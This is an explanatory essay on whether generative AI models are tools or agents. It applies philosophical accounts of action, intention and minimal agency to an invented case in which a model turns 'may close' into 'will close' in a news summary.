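# Tools or agents: whether generative AI has agency, how it can interfere with human intentions, and who answers for what it publishes

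## What do tool, agent, will and intention mean in this dispute?

Generative artificial intelligence is software that produces new text, images or sound in response to an input, using a model trained on large amounts of data. Some people who study it consider a generative model a tool, a thing whose purpose comes wholly from the people who make or use it, as a pencil's does. Others consider it an agent of some kind, something that acts. The dispute belongs to the philosophy of action, which studies the difference between what someone does and what merely happens to them. It also matters in practice because people now publish and rely on a great deal of text that no person composed, and some of that text is wrong.

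Engineers and most philosophers mean different things by "agent". "Intention" and "intentionality" look alike but also differ in meaning, and writers often leave "will" undefined. An invented case helps to distinguish these terms.

### The library summary

In an invented example, a reporter on a local paper writes that the council may close a library and will vote on it in March. A colleague gives the article to a generative model, asks for a version short enough for the home page, and posts the result. The published summary says that the council will close the library.

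Nobody intended the change. The reporter wrote "may", the colleague wanted the same news in fewer words, and the engineers who built the model had never heard of the town. Their intentions don't explain how the wrong word got there.

The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities for what comes next:

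p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

Here z(i) is the score of token i, the sum runs over every token j in the vocabulary, and T, the "temperature", is a setting that the operator chooses. The scores depend on a very large set of numbers inside the model, which no engineer wrote by hand. In pre-training, a procedure runs through an enormous body of text, has the model predict each next token, and slightly adjusts the numbers to make the actual next token more probable. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, call most current systems "essentially token-prediction machines". They add that the layered networks also develop higher-order patterns that can work rather like categories, and that the systems show some ability to generalise to new uses.

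Suppose the summary so far reads "The council", and at a temperature of 1 the model gives "may" a probability of 0.6, "will" 0.3 and "could" 0.1 (again, invented numbers). To sample, the software draws one token at random in those proportions, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation on the longer text. About three drafts in ten would say "will". Halving the temperature squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, which gives roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, so the wrong word, "will", still appears in about one draft in five. With the temperature close to zero, the software takes the top-ranked token nearly every time and "will" all but disappears, but only because "may" happened to rank first. Once the software has added "will", the model bases every later prediction on text that includes it, so the rest of the sentence will probably agree with it.

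Pre-training alone produces a model that continues text. To make it respond usefully to requests, developers commonly train it further on human ratings. People compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one, and a second model learns to predict their choices. It gives each answer a score r, such that the predicted probability of raters preferring answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))). The developers then adjust the first model so that its answers score higher. If the raters tended to prefer brisk, confident sentences, this makes the model more likely to write them, even where the facts are uncertain.

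The prompt is all the text the model receives before it produces any of its own. In the library case, this includes the article, the colleague's request and probably some standing instructions from the company that sells the service. Asking for a home-page line may itself push the model towards a flat statement, if most home-page lines in its training text were flat statements.

Nobody at any step in this causal story aims to have the town read "will", but the story doesn't settle whether the model is an agent. A neuroscientist could in principle tell a similar story about the cells and signals in the reporter's brain, and few people would conclude that the reporter never does anything on purpose. To decide whether the model is an agent, we need some account of what an agent is.

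### Two senses of "agent"

Engineering has a low standard for what counts as an agent. The philosopher Wong, in *Interrogating artificial agency*, quotes the field's best-known textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which defines artificial intelligence as the study of agents that receive "percepts" from their environment and perform actions. Each agent implements a function that maps sequences of percepts to actions. A thermostat qualifies because it registers a temperature and switches a heater on or off. The model in the library case also qualifies if the prompt counts as its percept and the summary as its action.

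In the narrower philosophical sense, an agent acts for reasons or goals of its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* notes that the word can apply to anything that has effects, but that philosophers usually reserve it for beings that perform intentional actions. In this narrower sense, a cat stalking a bird could be an agent, but a fire burning a log could not.

A thermostat is therefore both a tool, because the householder and the manufacturer supply its whole purpose, and an agent in the engineer's sense, because of how it works. "Tool" and "agent" are alternatives only when "agent" has its philosophical meaning. The phrase "AI agent" can mislead here. It refers to a generative model run in a loop with memory and software tools, so that it can carry out many steps without a person prompting each one, but it doesn't specify whose goals the system pursues. *Comparative Perspectives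 on Agency* (Facal, 2026), the report of a May 2026 symposium of philosophers and AI researchers, describes how public and sometimes scientific discussion shifts from one sense to the other, until people attribute "decisions" and "intentions" to systems that were called agents in the engineer's sense.

Wong finds it odd that AI researchers are cautious about claiming that their systems understand anything, yet the textbook assumes from the start that these systems act. He also separates two questions that philosophers tend to run together: whether a piece of behaviour was an action or merely something that happened to the system, and whether the system can act at all. Philosophers have mostly studied healthy adult humans, whose status as agents nobody seriously doubts, so they went straight to the question about behaviour. With a machine, one must first establish whether it can act, because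 until then it makes no sense to ask whether writing "will" was the model's action or its slip.

Chai and Railton would rather not draw a line. They describe agency by seven capacities that come in degrees:

- representing the environment, the system's own state and the behaviour open to it
- having or acquiring goals
- assigning expected values to possible behaviour
- selecting behaviour on that basis
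- planning and self-monitoring
- learning from the gap between what the system expected and what happened
- doing all this more or less without outside control

A motion-sensitive light switch is near the bottom of the scale of agency because it gives a fixed response to a fixed stimulus. A sponge larva, which swims towards light and finds a place on the reef to anchor, and a robotic vacuum cleaner that learns the map of a room are somewhat higher. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny the larva or the vacuum cleaner "some title to being an agent", as long as we keep their limits in mind. They say that, for now, the people who operate AI systems specify most of the systems' goals.

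One central disagreement is whether that last fact matters. At the 2026 symposium the philosopher Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre argued that an agent must pursue its own ends, and that present systems interact and adapt but receive their goals from outside. Jeff Sebo, another philosopher on the same panel, warned against holding machines to a stricter standard than people, whose goals come from biology and upbringing. He has a point, because if "one's own" meant "uncaused", nobody would have any goals of their own. The main accounts of agency differ largely over what it does mean.

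### Intention and intentionality

An intention is a commitment to do something, or the aim with which someone does it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three forms of intention. A reporter may intend to file a story by six o'clock, which is an intention for the future. She may be typing with the further intention of informing readers, which is an intention with which someone acts. And she may be typing intentionally, that is, on purpose. The main problem in the philosophy of intention is how these three forms are related.

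Intentionality is the property of being about something. The abstract of a book by Dennett gives the standard example as belief, which is always belief of something or belief that something is so. Intentions have intentionality, since an intention to file a story is about filing a story, but so do memories, fears and sentences. Much of the confusion arises because "intentional" can mean either "on purpose" or "about something".

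Philosophers also distinguish the intentionality that a mind has from derived intentionality, which is the meaning a thing has only because people give it one. Ink on a page can be about Napoleon because writers and readers use it that way. The false sentence on the newspaper's home page is about the council and the library, at least in this derived way. It would be about them even if a cat walking across the keyboard had typed it by chance. So the fact that a text means something doesn't show whether anyone or anything meant it.

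An example from the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe shows how intentions differ from beliefs. A man goes round a shop with a list, and a detective follows him, writing down what he puts in the basket. The two lists may be identical. But Thompson (1998), in *Intention*, explains that if a list doesn't match the basket, the detective corrects his list, while the shopper changes what is in the basket. Beliefs and reports have to fit the world, as the detective's list does, whereas the world has to come to fit an intention, as the basket does the shopper's list. The reporter's article and the summary are both reports, so the remedy for "will close" is to change the summary. The setting on a thermostat works more like the shopper's list, because the heater runs until the room matches the dial. This may be why people so easily call the setting the thermostat's "goal", although the householder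 chose it.

### Six accounts and the tests they pose

Six accounts of agency matter most to the dispute, and each supplies a test. The tests are easier to compare when applied to two examples of warming a room: a thermostat set to 20 degrees, and a woman who finds her kitchen cold and lights the stove.

#### Davidson: the right causes

The American philosopher Donald Davidson held in a 1963 paper that one explains an action by giving the agent's "primary reason", a desire for some end paired with a belief about how to reach it, and that this pair causes the action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* illustrates the argument with Larry, who goes to a barber because he wants a haircut. Larry might also want a bottle of cream soda and believe that the barber sells it. Either pair would make sense of the trip, but only the first explains it. Davidson argued that the difference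 can only be that only the first pair caused him to go.

The woman passes because her desire for a warm kitchen and her belief that the stove will warm it cause her to get up. But Davidson himself saw that causation alone is not enough. He imagined a climber who is holding another man on a rope, wants to be rid of the weight, and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip slackens. His belief and desire have caused the movement that would get him what he wants, yet he did not let go on purpose. So the belief and desire must cause the movement in the right way, and philosophers still disagree about what the right way is. A common answer is that the desire must keep guiding the movement, so that the movement would change if circumstances did (if the rope turned out to be sticky, for example).

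Unlike the climber's movement, the thermostat's switching follows changes in the room, but the thermostat seems to lack belief and desire. In an old-fashioned model, a strip of metal bends and closes a contact, and it is hard to find anything in the device that amounts to thinking that the room is cold. Davidson would have been stricter, since he thought that having such attitudes requires competence in a language. But the general causal theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it, concerns functional organisation. It requires inner states of the right sort to cause the right movements in the right way. It doesn't require those states to be biological, so a machine that had them could meet the definition.

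Davidson also argued that an action can be intentional under one description and unintentional under another, which applies to the library. Someone who flips a switch turns on the light and, without knowing it, alerts a burglar. Davidson counts this as one action with three descriptions, unintentional only under the last. Likewise, the colleague at the newspaper intentionally posted a summary and, by the same act, unintentionally misinformed the town. Misinforming the town is still the colleague's action, whatever one concludes about the model.

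#### Anscombe: answering "why?"

*The Intention of Intention* (Millgram, 2026) describes Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) as primarily an account of doing something on purpose. Her test is whether the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for a reason. Suppose a man is moving his arms up and down. Asked why, he says he is operating a pump. Asked why he is doing that, he says he is pumping water into a house. Asked why again, he says the water is poisoned and he wants to kill the people inside. Each answer gives a description under which he acts intentionally, and the series shows the order of means and ends. If he had replied "I wasn't aware I was doing that" at some step, he would not have been doing that thing intentionally.

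He must also know the answers without observing himself. Someone writing on a board knows what she is writing without looking, while anyone else would have to look to find out. Anscombe called this practical knowledge. The woman in the kitchen has it too. If asked why she is carrying wood, she can say, without first watching her own hands, that she is lighting the stove.

An engineer can say why the thermostat closed its switch, but only by examining the device, because the thermostat can't answer. Critics doubt that Anscombe's test is sound even for people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that "I didn't realise I was doing that" normally expresses complete unawareness, so the example shows at most that an agent can't be completely unaware of an intentional action, not that the agent needs knowledge of it in the full sense. Generative models add a difficulty that Anscombe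 had no reason to consider, because they readily produce a sentence in reply to "why?". Philosophers disagree about whether such a sentence gives a reason in her sense or is only more predicted text.

#### Bratman: plans that bind

Michael Bratman thought that intention involves a commitment that belief and desire lack. Someone may want clean teeth and know that this requires a visit to the dentist, but still not go until they form an intention to. In Bratman's theory, intentions about the future have two functions. First, they settle questions. A person who finds holidays in Daytona Beach and Poughkeepsie equally attractive can choose Daytona and stop deliberating. Second, they help coordinate plans. Once the person has chosen Daytona, they have to work out hotels and dates, and other people can rely on the choice. An intention could serve neither function if the person abandoned it at every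 passing doubt, so it must resist reconsideration. The person's means and ends must also be consistent with each other.

The woman might decide in August to heat with wood this winter. She then orders logs, books a chimney sweep and ignores an advertisement for oil. The thermostat's setting also persists, as her plan does, but the device never deliberated about it and has no further steps to work out. The setting changes as soon as someone turns the dial.

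Some philosophers deny that plans need a special mental state of this kind. Sergio Tenenbaum argues that intentional actions already extend through time, and that the ordinary requirements on carrying out an action in progress explain everything Bratman uses future-directed intentions to explain. Others hold that the division between intending to make an omelette and making it is largely arbitrary, because checking the fridge and buying the milk are already phases of making it. If they are right, Bratman's explanation of how plans bind later choices is wrong, but that binding still matters to agency.

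#### Frankfurt: endorsing one's desires

Harry Frankfurt argued in a 1971 paper that persons differ from other agents because they care about which of their desires move them. They have second-order desires, which are desires about their desires. The thermostat has none. Suppose the woman wants a fire but has also resolved to save wood, and she wants her desire to save wood to determine what she does. If she leaves the stove unlit for that reason, she acts on a desire with which she "identifies". If she lights it anyway, she acts on a desire that she would rather not be moved by.

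A thing that fails this test may still have some form of agency. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several levels of action, from involuntary behaviour, through the goal-directed activity of a spider (Frankfurt's own example) and intentional action, to the autonomous acts of self-conscious people. Frankfurt's test concerns the highest level.

Gary Watson objected that a second-order desire is just one more desire, so it is unclear why it should represent the person's own view. David Velleman raised a related worry about the causal theory as a whole. He argued that people can disown any of the motives that cause their behaviour, so a list of motives and effects leaves out the agent unless some motive plays the agent's part. He proposed that the desire to act in accordance with reasons plays this part. Alfred Mele replied that no desire can be the agent, because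 agents deliberate and decide, and desires do neither. On Mele's view, the agent is the human being, who still takes part in an action even when doing so badly.

Together, Frankfurt's and Bratman's accounts let us define "will" as the capacity to set one's own ends and hold to them. Frankfurt's is about setting ends, or at least about which ends a person makes her own, and Bratman's is about holding to them. A being can act without a will in this sense, as the spider does and perhaps a very young child does too.

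#### Dennett: predicting by belief and desire

Daniel Dennett proposed a different sort of test in *Intentional Systems* (1971), which examines systems whose behaviour one can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to them. He contrasted three ways to predict what a thing will do. Taking the physical stance means using the laws of physics. Taking the design stance means relying on what the thing is for, as people usually do with an alarm clock. Taking the intentional stance means treating the thing as if it had beliefs and desires and acted rationally on them. "Intentional" here comes from intentionality, and taking this stance doesn't require assuming anything about what is going on inside the thing.

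The woman passes easily. Anyone who knows that she is cold and that there is wood in the shed can guess what she will do next, and in practice no one could predict this from physics. The thermostat also passes, in a weaker sense. According to the London Review of Books' *Dennett's Ark*, Dennett sometimes extended the stance even to a thermostat. If we say that it wants the room at 20 degrees and thinks the room is colder, we can correctly predict that it will turn on the heater.

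*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes tightening the test with what it calls the unity condition. An animal seeks food in many different ways and in response to many different sensory inputs, and no single chemical explanation covers just those cases. "It wants food and does what it thinks will provide food" does cover them, so the talk of wanting is justified. The case for the thermostat looks weak on this condition, because it has one way of keeping a room warm and a single mechanism accounts for every instance, so the talk of wanting adds nothing.

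There is a deeper disagreement about what passing would prove. Dennett's *True Believers* sets out two opposed views of belief. For a realist, whether someone has a particular belief is like whether they have a particular virus, an objective internal fact that observers can often guess reliably. For an interpretationist, it is more like whether someone has style or talent. On the realist view, successfully predicting a machine's behavior is at best evidence of agency, and someone has to look inside the machine, whereas on the interpretationist view there may be nothing further to find.

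#### Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde: minimal agency

All five tests so far start from adult humans, or at least from beliefs and desires. Pacherie (2026) writes in *Agency* that starting from intentional action makes it difficult to say anything positive about simpler forms of agency. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency*, start from very simple living systems and set three conditions. An agent must be an individual distinct from its surroundings (individuality), be a source of activity that acts on its surroundings as well as being acted on (interactional asymmetry), and regulate that activity by its own norms (normativity). Their definition adds that an agent helps to keep itself in existence by adjusting how it interacts with its environment. A bacterium qualifies because it has a membrane, moves about, and can live or die, so some of what happens to it is good or bad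 for it.

The woman also qualifies, even before she thinks about stoves, because her body regulates its own temperature and a cold enough kitchen would kill her. The thermostat mostly doesn't qualify. Its boundaries depend on who draws the diagram, which could include only the box on the wall, the box and the heater, or the whole heating system. It does act on the room, but the norm of 20 degrees is the householder's. If the room freezes, nothing has gone wrong for the thermostat, and keeping the room warm doesn't help it continue to exist.

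The abstract of *Defining Agency* states that the organisation its definition requires is not restricted to living organisms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, reads the account as requiring metabolic self-maintenance, and concludes that artificial systems are not capable even of minimal agency. The two statements are compatible if the encyclopedia's conclusion covers only existing machines. An artefact that really maintained itself could in principle qualify, and the encyclopedia quotes the paper's own remark that the definition shows "how much is still needed".

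### Why the tests disagree

The accounts can be roughly ordered by how much they require of an agent, much like the three levels Sebo distinguished at the 2026 symposium. Minimal agency is goal-directed behaviour with some adaptive autonomy. Intentional agency adds beliefs, desires and intentions, and rational agency adds reflection on those beliefs and desires. The scheme is useful because different moral questions attach to different levels. Sebo recommends asking which capacities matter for the question at hand, not whether machines are "really" agents.

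But the six tests do not form a ladder, because passing a higher one does not require passing those below it. The thermostat passes Dennett's test, at least in a thin sense, but fails that of Barandiaran and colleagues. A bacterium passes their test but would fail Davidson's. A machine could conceivably have states that work just as beliefs and desires do, yet do nothing to keep itself going. A causal theorist would count it as an agent, while Barandiaran and colleagues would deny it even minimal agency.

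The disagreement comes partly from a difference in method, which Wong describes. Some researchers take an architectural approach. Like physiologists, they study how clear cases of agents are organised internally and look for the same organisation elsewhere. Wong places Anscombe and the causal theorists in this group because they all require a faculty of reason. Others take a behavioural approach, like a field biologist who can only watch and interact with an unknown species. Dennett's test fits this approach. Fluent text can be strong evidence of agency on a behavioural approach but very weak evidence on an architectural one. Two philosophers may therefore agree on every fact about a generative model and still disagree about whether it is an agent.

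### Two kinds of interference

Whether the model in the library case is a tool or an agent, it interfered with what people were trying to do, in two ways that call for different remedies.

The colleague asked for a shorter article and got one with a different claim. This is departure from instructions, meaning that the system does something other than what the person asked or allowed. It doesn't require agency, since a thermostat with a stuck contact also departs from its setting. With a generative model, however, the person in charge may be unable to explain the departure afterwards. *Conceptualizing Agency*, by Zhang and Varshney, applies Anscombe's test to the user of such a system. It describes a man who draws a robot and has an AI tool produce part of the sketch. Asked why the shading looks as it does, he can only say that the AI rendered it that way. He could explain an accident with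 watercolours by reference to technique, but he lacks that practical knowledge of the AI's shading. The colleague can likewise say why there is a summary and why it is short, but not why it says "will".

Zhang and Varshney infer that such tools may reduce their users' intentional agency. That seems right for the part of the work that the user can't explain, though the loss isn't inevitable. A colleague who compared the summary with the article before posting it would have caught the word and could have answered for the final text, no matter what produced the draft.

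The other kind of interference affects readers. A resident who had planned to speak at the March meeting reads that the council will close the library, assumes the matter is decided, and stays at home. The system has shaped her intentions by changing what she believes. She gave the model no instructions, so it could not have departed from hers. Nobody pressured her either, and her plan was sensible given the false premise. At the symposium, Xabier Barandiaran, who doubts that current systems are agents, argued that they can still profoundly transform human agency because they operate within the language and social settings through which people coordinate and make decisions.

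Either kind can occur without the other. If the colleague had noticed the error and deleted the summary, the departure would not have shaped any reader's intentions. A model that writes a persuasive leaflet exactly as its user asked still shapes intentions. Checking whether a system followed its instructions will therefore miss some of the ways it affects people.

The case also shows why four questions need separate answers. Whether the system is an agent depends on which of the six tests one accepts. Even if it is an agent, it may not have a will, since a spider can be an agent without setting itself ends. Whether it steers people depends on its effects, and things that are not agents can have such effects too. The layout of a supermarket, for example, changes what shoppers buy. Who answers for the outcome depends on law and morality as well as on the facts about the system. When a dog bites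 someone, its owner may have to pay for the injury even though the dog acted.

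## Why do some philosophers say that a generative model is only a tool?

Philosophers who call a generative model only a tool answer Wong's question by saying that such a system can't act at all. In their view, the model changed a word in the library story as a faulty printer might have, and this wasn't an action. They have several separate arguments, so a reader who rejects one may still accept another.

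### Borrowed meaning

If everything in a model gets its meaning from people, as the words of the false summary do, the model has only derived intentionality. It is then hard to see how the model could act for a reason, because a reason presumably has to mean something to whoever acts on it.

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, builds this thought into an argument about moral responsibility:

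1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to what it does.
2. Such commitment requires intrinsic intentionality, meaning states that are meaningful to the one who has them, and the capacity to regard one's actions as one's own.
3. An agent of this kind has free will in the sense that matters for responsibility.
4. Models built on the transformer, the design behind most current language models, have neither intrinsic intentionality nor that capacity.
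5. So they are not proper subjects of moral responsibility.

Someone who deliberately deceives a friend shows a commitment, though a bad one, and can be blamed, while someone who hurts a friend during an epileptic seizure shows no commitment. Keshet supports the fourth premise, the controversial one, with a contrast. A person who looks into a yard and thinks "There is a dog in the yard" is mistaken if there is no dog. A thermometer that shows 22°C in a colder room is malfunctioning, not mistaken, and its reading is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way.

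He groups language models with the thermometer, for reasons that go back to John Searle and Stevan Harnad. Searle argued that handling symbols by formal rules is not enough to understand them. Harnad asked how symbols could get any meaning of their own if each one connects only to other symbols. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) retells a thought experiment by Bender and Koller that illustrates the same worry. A very intelligent octopus observes the messages two stranded people send each other, learns to predict them, and eventually impersonates one of the two. It can keep up the small talk, but it fails when a good answer depends on connecting the words to circumstances it can't observe.

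Some models now take in images and sound as well as text. Keshet thinks this changes little, because studies find that text tends to dominate these models' output and that they underuse the other inputs.

The strongest reply draws on theories of what makes a state represent something. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein consider several families of these theories. Roughly, a state might represent what it carries information about, what causes it, what it resembles in structure, or what it has the function of tracking. None of these theories requires an outside reader to supply the meaning, and Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet key conditions of each.

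Freire and colleagues describe an experiment that shows what such a state might look like. Li and colleagues trained a model only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. It developed an internal representation of the board, and when the researchers changed that representation, the model's behaviour changed too. Unlike a thermometer's reading, which does nothing until someone looks at it, this representation affected the model's moves whether or not anyone knew it was there.

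That is good evidence against treating everything inside a model as ink on a page, but it doesn't meet Keshet's requirement. The metal strip in a thermostat also tracks the temperature and controls the heater without anyone reading it, and few people would conclude that the temperature means something *to* the thermostat. Freire and colleagues add that a mapping between a model's internal states and the world doesn't establish that the model represents the world, since models can have similar internal geometries while responding to different properties of their input.

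But Keshet gives no independent test for whether something is meaningful to a system. He also allows that intrinsic intentionality may be physical. If it is, then some physical mechanisms have it, and describing a model's mechanism isn't enough to show that the model lacks it. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) suggests that everyday practice gives people some grounds, open to later correction, for ascribing knowledge, beliefs and desires to language models, provided that they understand those states in an undemanding way. It suggests more caution about conscious experience, which is more demanding. Keshet's "meaningful for the subject" seems closer to conscious experience in what it demands, and a good deal of agency may not need it.

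#### Is sampling a kind of choice?

A model can write "may" on one run and "will" on the next because it picks its words partly at random. This can look like a decision, but Keshet argues that a random draw makes the output unpredictable without adding an author. His point also counts against a proposal by Attah, reported by Freire and colleagues, that models may have communicative intentions in a weak sense because they have "degrees of freedom within a system of choices", since a roulette wheel also has many possible outcomes but no intentions.

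Keshet is right about this, but the point proves less than his title suggests. With the temperature close to zero, the randomness practically disappears and the model gives the same summary nearly every time. It would be odd if that setting changed whether the model is an agent. Anything in the model that resembles weighing alternatives would have to happen earlier, while it computes the scores, so the random draw at the end isn't evidence for either side.

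Keshet extends the argument to reasoning models, which produce intermediate steps or several candidate answers before giving a final answer. Such a model may pick the most frequent or most consistent candidate. He calls this statistical selection because the model doesn't recognise the candidates as competing reasons or endorse one as its own conclusion.

One of his supporting claims, that sampling plays no part in training, is true of pre-training, in which the model predicts existing text, but not of all training. When developers train a model on ratings of its answers, the model must first produce those answers by sampling. Developers of reasoning models also commonly have software check sampled answers to mathematical or programming problems and reward the correct ones. The training signal then depends on whether an answer is right, and not only on statistical regularities in language.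 This doesn't show that a model stands behind its answers, but it removes one reason for thinking that only patterns in existing text could have shaped them.

#### Keshet's answers to objections

A follower of Dennett might object that a model is an agent if we can usefully treat it as having beliefs and desires. Keshet answers that this "intentional stance" is a method of prediction and doesn't reveal what a system is. Freire and colleagues read Dennett in much the same way. We can often predict a chess program most easily by saying that it "wants" to protect its queen, without assuming anything about the program's real nature. Keshet's answer works against anyone who infers hidden mental facts from useful predictions. An interpretationist, however, denies that there are any further facts to find, and Keshet assumes otherwise without arguing the point.

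Functionalists hold that a state counts as a belief or a desire because of its causal role, whatever it is made of. Keshet replies that matching a person's inputs and outputs doesn't make a system's states meaningful to it. A functionalist can agree, because functionalism also takes account of what happens inside. Two calculators might give identical answers, one by doing the sums and the other by looking them up in a table, and a functionalist would distinguish them. Keshet also asserts that even the right inner organisation would be insufficient without intrinsic meaning and authorship, which functionalists deny. He could still be right that present models fail the functionalist's test, but he would have to show it by examining their inner workings.

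Keshet's answer to compatibilists is better. They think that a free action can have causes of the right kind, typically a mechanism that responds to reasons. Keshet accepts this but argues that models do not meet this condition, because statistical correlations govern their behaviour and they do not recognise reasons as reasons. He gives a similar reply to the objection that models can produce sophisticated moral arguments. In one context a model may produce the claim that people ought to keep promises, and in another a justification for breaking them, but it has no capacity to reconcile the two.

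List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, agrees that it doesn't matter whether the algorithms are indeterministic. He thinks we should ask whether we have good explanatory reasons to view the system as an intentional agent that can choose between alternatives. On that approach, describing a model as statistical correlation doesn't settle whether it is an agent, just as describing a person as neurons doesn't settle whether the person is one. One could instead vary the reasons given to the model and see how its output changes. For example, someone might add a line to the library article stressing that the council has decided nothing. The model would pass the test if it then switched from "will" to "may" but didn't change its wording in response to irrelevant additions. If it passed many such tests, it would be responding to reasons in at least a modest sense. It might still fail Keshet's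 stricter demand that it treat them as reasons and stand by the result.

Even if all of Keshet's premises are true, they don't show that a model is a tool. A cat that kills a bird isn't morally responsible, but it is still an agent, because hunting is something it does. To conclude that a model isn't an agent because it isn't responsible, one must also assume that even the simplest agent needs states that mean something to it.

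### Borrowed goals

Suppose a newspaper sets an AI agent to keep its home page up to date. The system searches the archive for background and drafts several headlines, and nobody told it to do either. Are those its own goals? A sceptic can argue as follows:

1. A sub-goal has a point only because of the goal that it serves.
2. The goals that an AI system's sub-goals ultimately serve come from people.
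3. If everything a thing does has its point only in other people's goals, the thing is a tool.
4. So a generative model is a tool, however many sub-goals it devises.

Searching the archive matters because it serves the newspaper's goal of having a good home page, and the search would be pointless if the newspaper closed. Freire and colleagues call such systems "agentic tools". They can pursue specified goals with some independence, but their objectives and constraints still come from how people design and use them.

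Some people who take the comparison between minds and models seriously support the second premise. Science and Culture's *Is Anyone Home in the Machine?* (2026), which previews a conference discussion, reports that Gaurav Suri and Jay McClelland argue in *The Emergent Mind* that human thought and the abilities of language models both emerge from large networks of simple interacting units. Yet they also write that today's AI systems "generally lack goal systems of their own". The goals that organise the systems' behaviour belong largely to the designers, who choose the training data and the rewards. The philosopher Jay Richards, Suri's partner in the planned discussion, concludes more generally that machines remain tools for human purposes however capable they become. Suri, however, thinks engineers could someday build goal systems into AI, with caution and guardrails.

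The obvious reply is Sebo's point that human goals also come from outside, from evolution and upbringing. A defender of the tool view may say that evolution has no purpose, whereas a model's developers do, so only the model is carrying out someone else's purpose. But this difference can't be decisive either. If a father raises his daughter to become a doctor and she takes to medicine, becoming a doctor is her goal, even though he planned it.

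So knowing where a goal came from isn't enough to know whose it is now. The third premise also looks doubtful, at least unless "everything" is defined carefully. A courier who finds a short cut is serving her employer's goal, but she isn't a tool, because she has her own reasons for doing the job. The sceptic needs to claim that a model has nothing corresponding to those reasons.

Suri and McClelland's remark can support that claim because it combines a point about origins with one about organisation. Human brains have systems through which a goal can shape planning and reasoning, sometimes for a decade or more. If models lack anything comparable, then the daughter and the model differ in what they can do with a goal once they have it, and it no longer matters where the goal came from. This version of the argument seems to me worth defending, but it is partly an empirical claim and could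 stop being true. Training might also give a system aims that its developers never chose, and then the second premise would be false.

### No self to maintain

A bacterium has no upbringing and no plans, but Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde count it as an agent because it keeps itself going. Their three conditions of minimal agency yield an argument that doesn't depend on language or on the origin of goals:

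1. An agent is an individual that helps to sustain itself, acts as a source of its dealings with its surroundings, and regulates those dealings by norms that arise from its own need to continue.
2. A language model doesn't sustain itself, has no such norms, and is at most partly the source of what it does.
3. So a language model is not an agent.

The first condition was individuality. A bacterium makes its own membrane, whereas engineers build, store and run a language model. It is also hard to say whether the individual would be the file of learned numbers, the computation that uses them, or the chips, which could also run other programs, such as a weather forecast. Answering a question doesn't change the model's learned numbers, and other software stores any memory of the exchange as text.

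The next issue is normativity. A bacterium's survival depends on what it does, but a model has nothing like this at stake when it writes a false sentence. People set the standards for its output when they chose the measure of error in pre-training and the ratings that came later. Sceptics sometimes add that a model never notices a mistake until someone points it out. That was true of earlier chatbots, but reasoning models often correct themselves midway through an answer. Sceptics can reply that developers rewarded the models for doing so.

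Interactional asymmetry is the condition that a model comes closest to meeting. An ordinary chatbot waits for a prompt and reacts to it, but an AI agent can respond to one request with a long series of steps, each building on the model's own earlier output. More of the activity then comes from the system, although it still lacks norms of its own for regulating that activity.

Philosophers who deny that a model is an agent may prefer to call it an automaton that works in language, rather than a simple tool like a hammer. An automaton runs without help, but it isn't autonomous, because it doesn't set its own norms. One might picture the model as a library that can hold a conversation. It was trained on texts that people wrote for their own purposes, so its output resembles purposeful speech, and later training keeps that output within limits that people find useful. On this view, the purposes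 that a user seems to find in the conversation are traces of those writers' purposes.

The main objection is that the first premise may make life a condition of agency by definition. If "agent" just means something that keeps itself in existence, then a language model trivially isn't one, and we learn nothing about whether it plans or pursues ends. The definition also fits some human cases badly. A hunger striker, for example, acts deliberately and for reasons, even though her action threatens her survival.

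Supporters of the account answer the hunger striker case by saying that a person sustains a mental life as well as a biological one, made up of habits, commitments and a sense of who she is. By refusing food, she maintains that self even as her body weakens. This is a good answer, but it weakens the case against machine agency, because if a self-sustaining pattern of habits is enough, metabolism isn't strictly necessary. A future system might keep a lasting record of its own conduct, depend on that record for what it did next, and be able to lose it. The account doesn't settle whether such a system would have a self to maintain. It therefore supports only the modest conclusion that today's chatbots lack one kind of organisation, which a causal theorist can accept while still calling them agents.

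### Fixed objectives

The bacterium appears again in the work of Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, but they put more weight on flexibility. They distinguish three kinds of agency:

- **Basic agency** is goal-directed behaviour that responds to the surroundings. Its criteria, which they take from Floridi and Sanders, are interaction with an environment, independence from constant outside direction, and the ability to change through experience.
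- **Autonomous agency** adds the ability to set one's own goals, a genuine choice among worthwhile options, and the capacity to reflect on one's values and revise them. Joseph Raz's example of a man stuck in a pit shows why the options matter. He can drink a drop of water now or later, but he is hardly directing his own life.
- **Moral agency**, on the standard view, requires rational deliberation and a grasp of moral requirements. A bear that steals food from campers is an agent, but no one should blame it for theft.

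They find that present AI systems lack even basic agency:

1. Basic agency requires a system to pursue aims of its own and to adapt to what happens to it.
2. Present AI systems operate within the rigid boundaries of pre-programmed objectives and do not learn from experience in use.
3. So they have neither basic agency nor, for the same reasons among others, full autonomy.

These philosophers grant that a self-driving car is more independent than a remote-controlled one, since it can navigate without a person steering it. They call this machine autonomy and put it near the bottom of a scale that has the self-direction of mature humans at the top.

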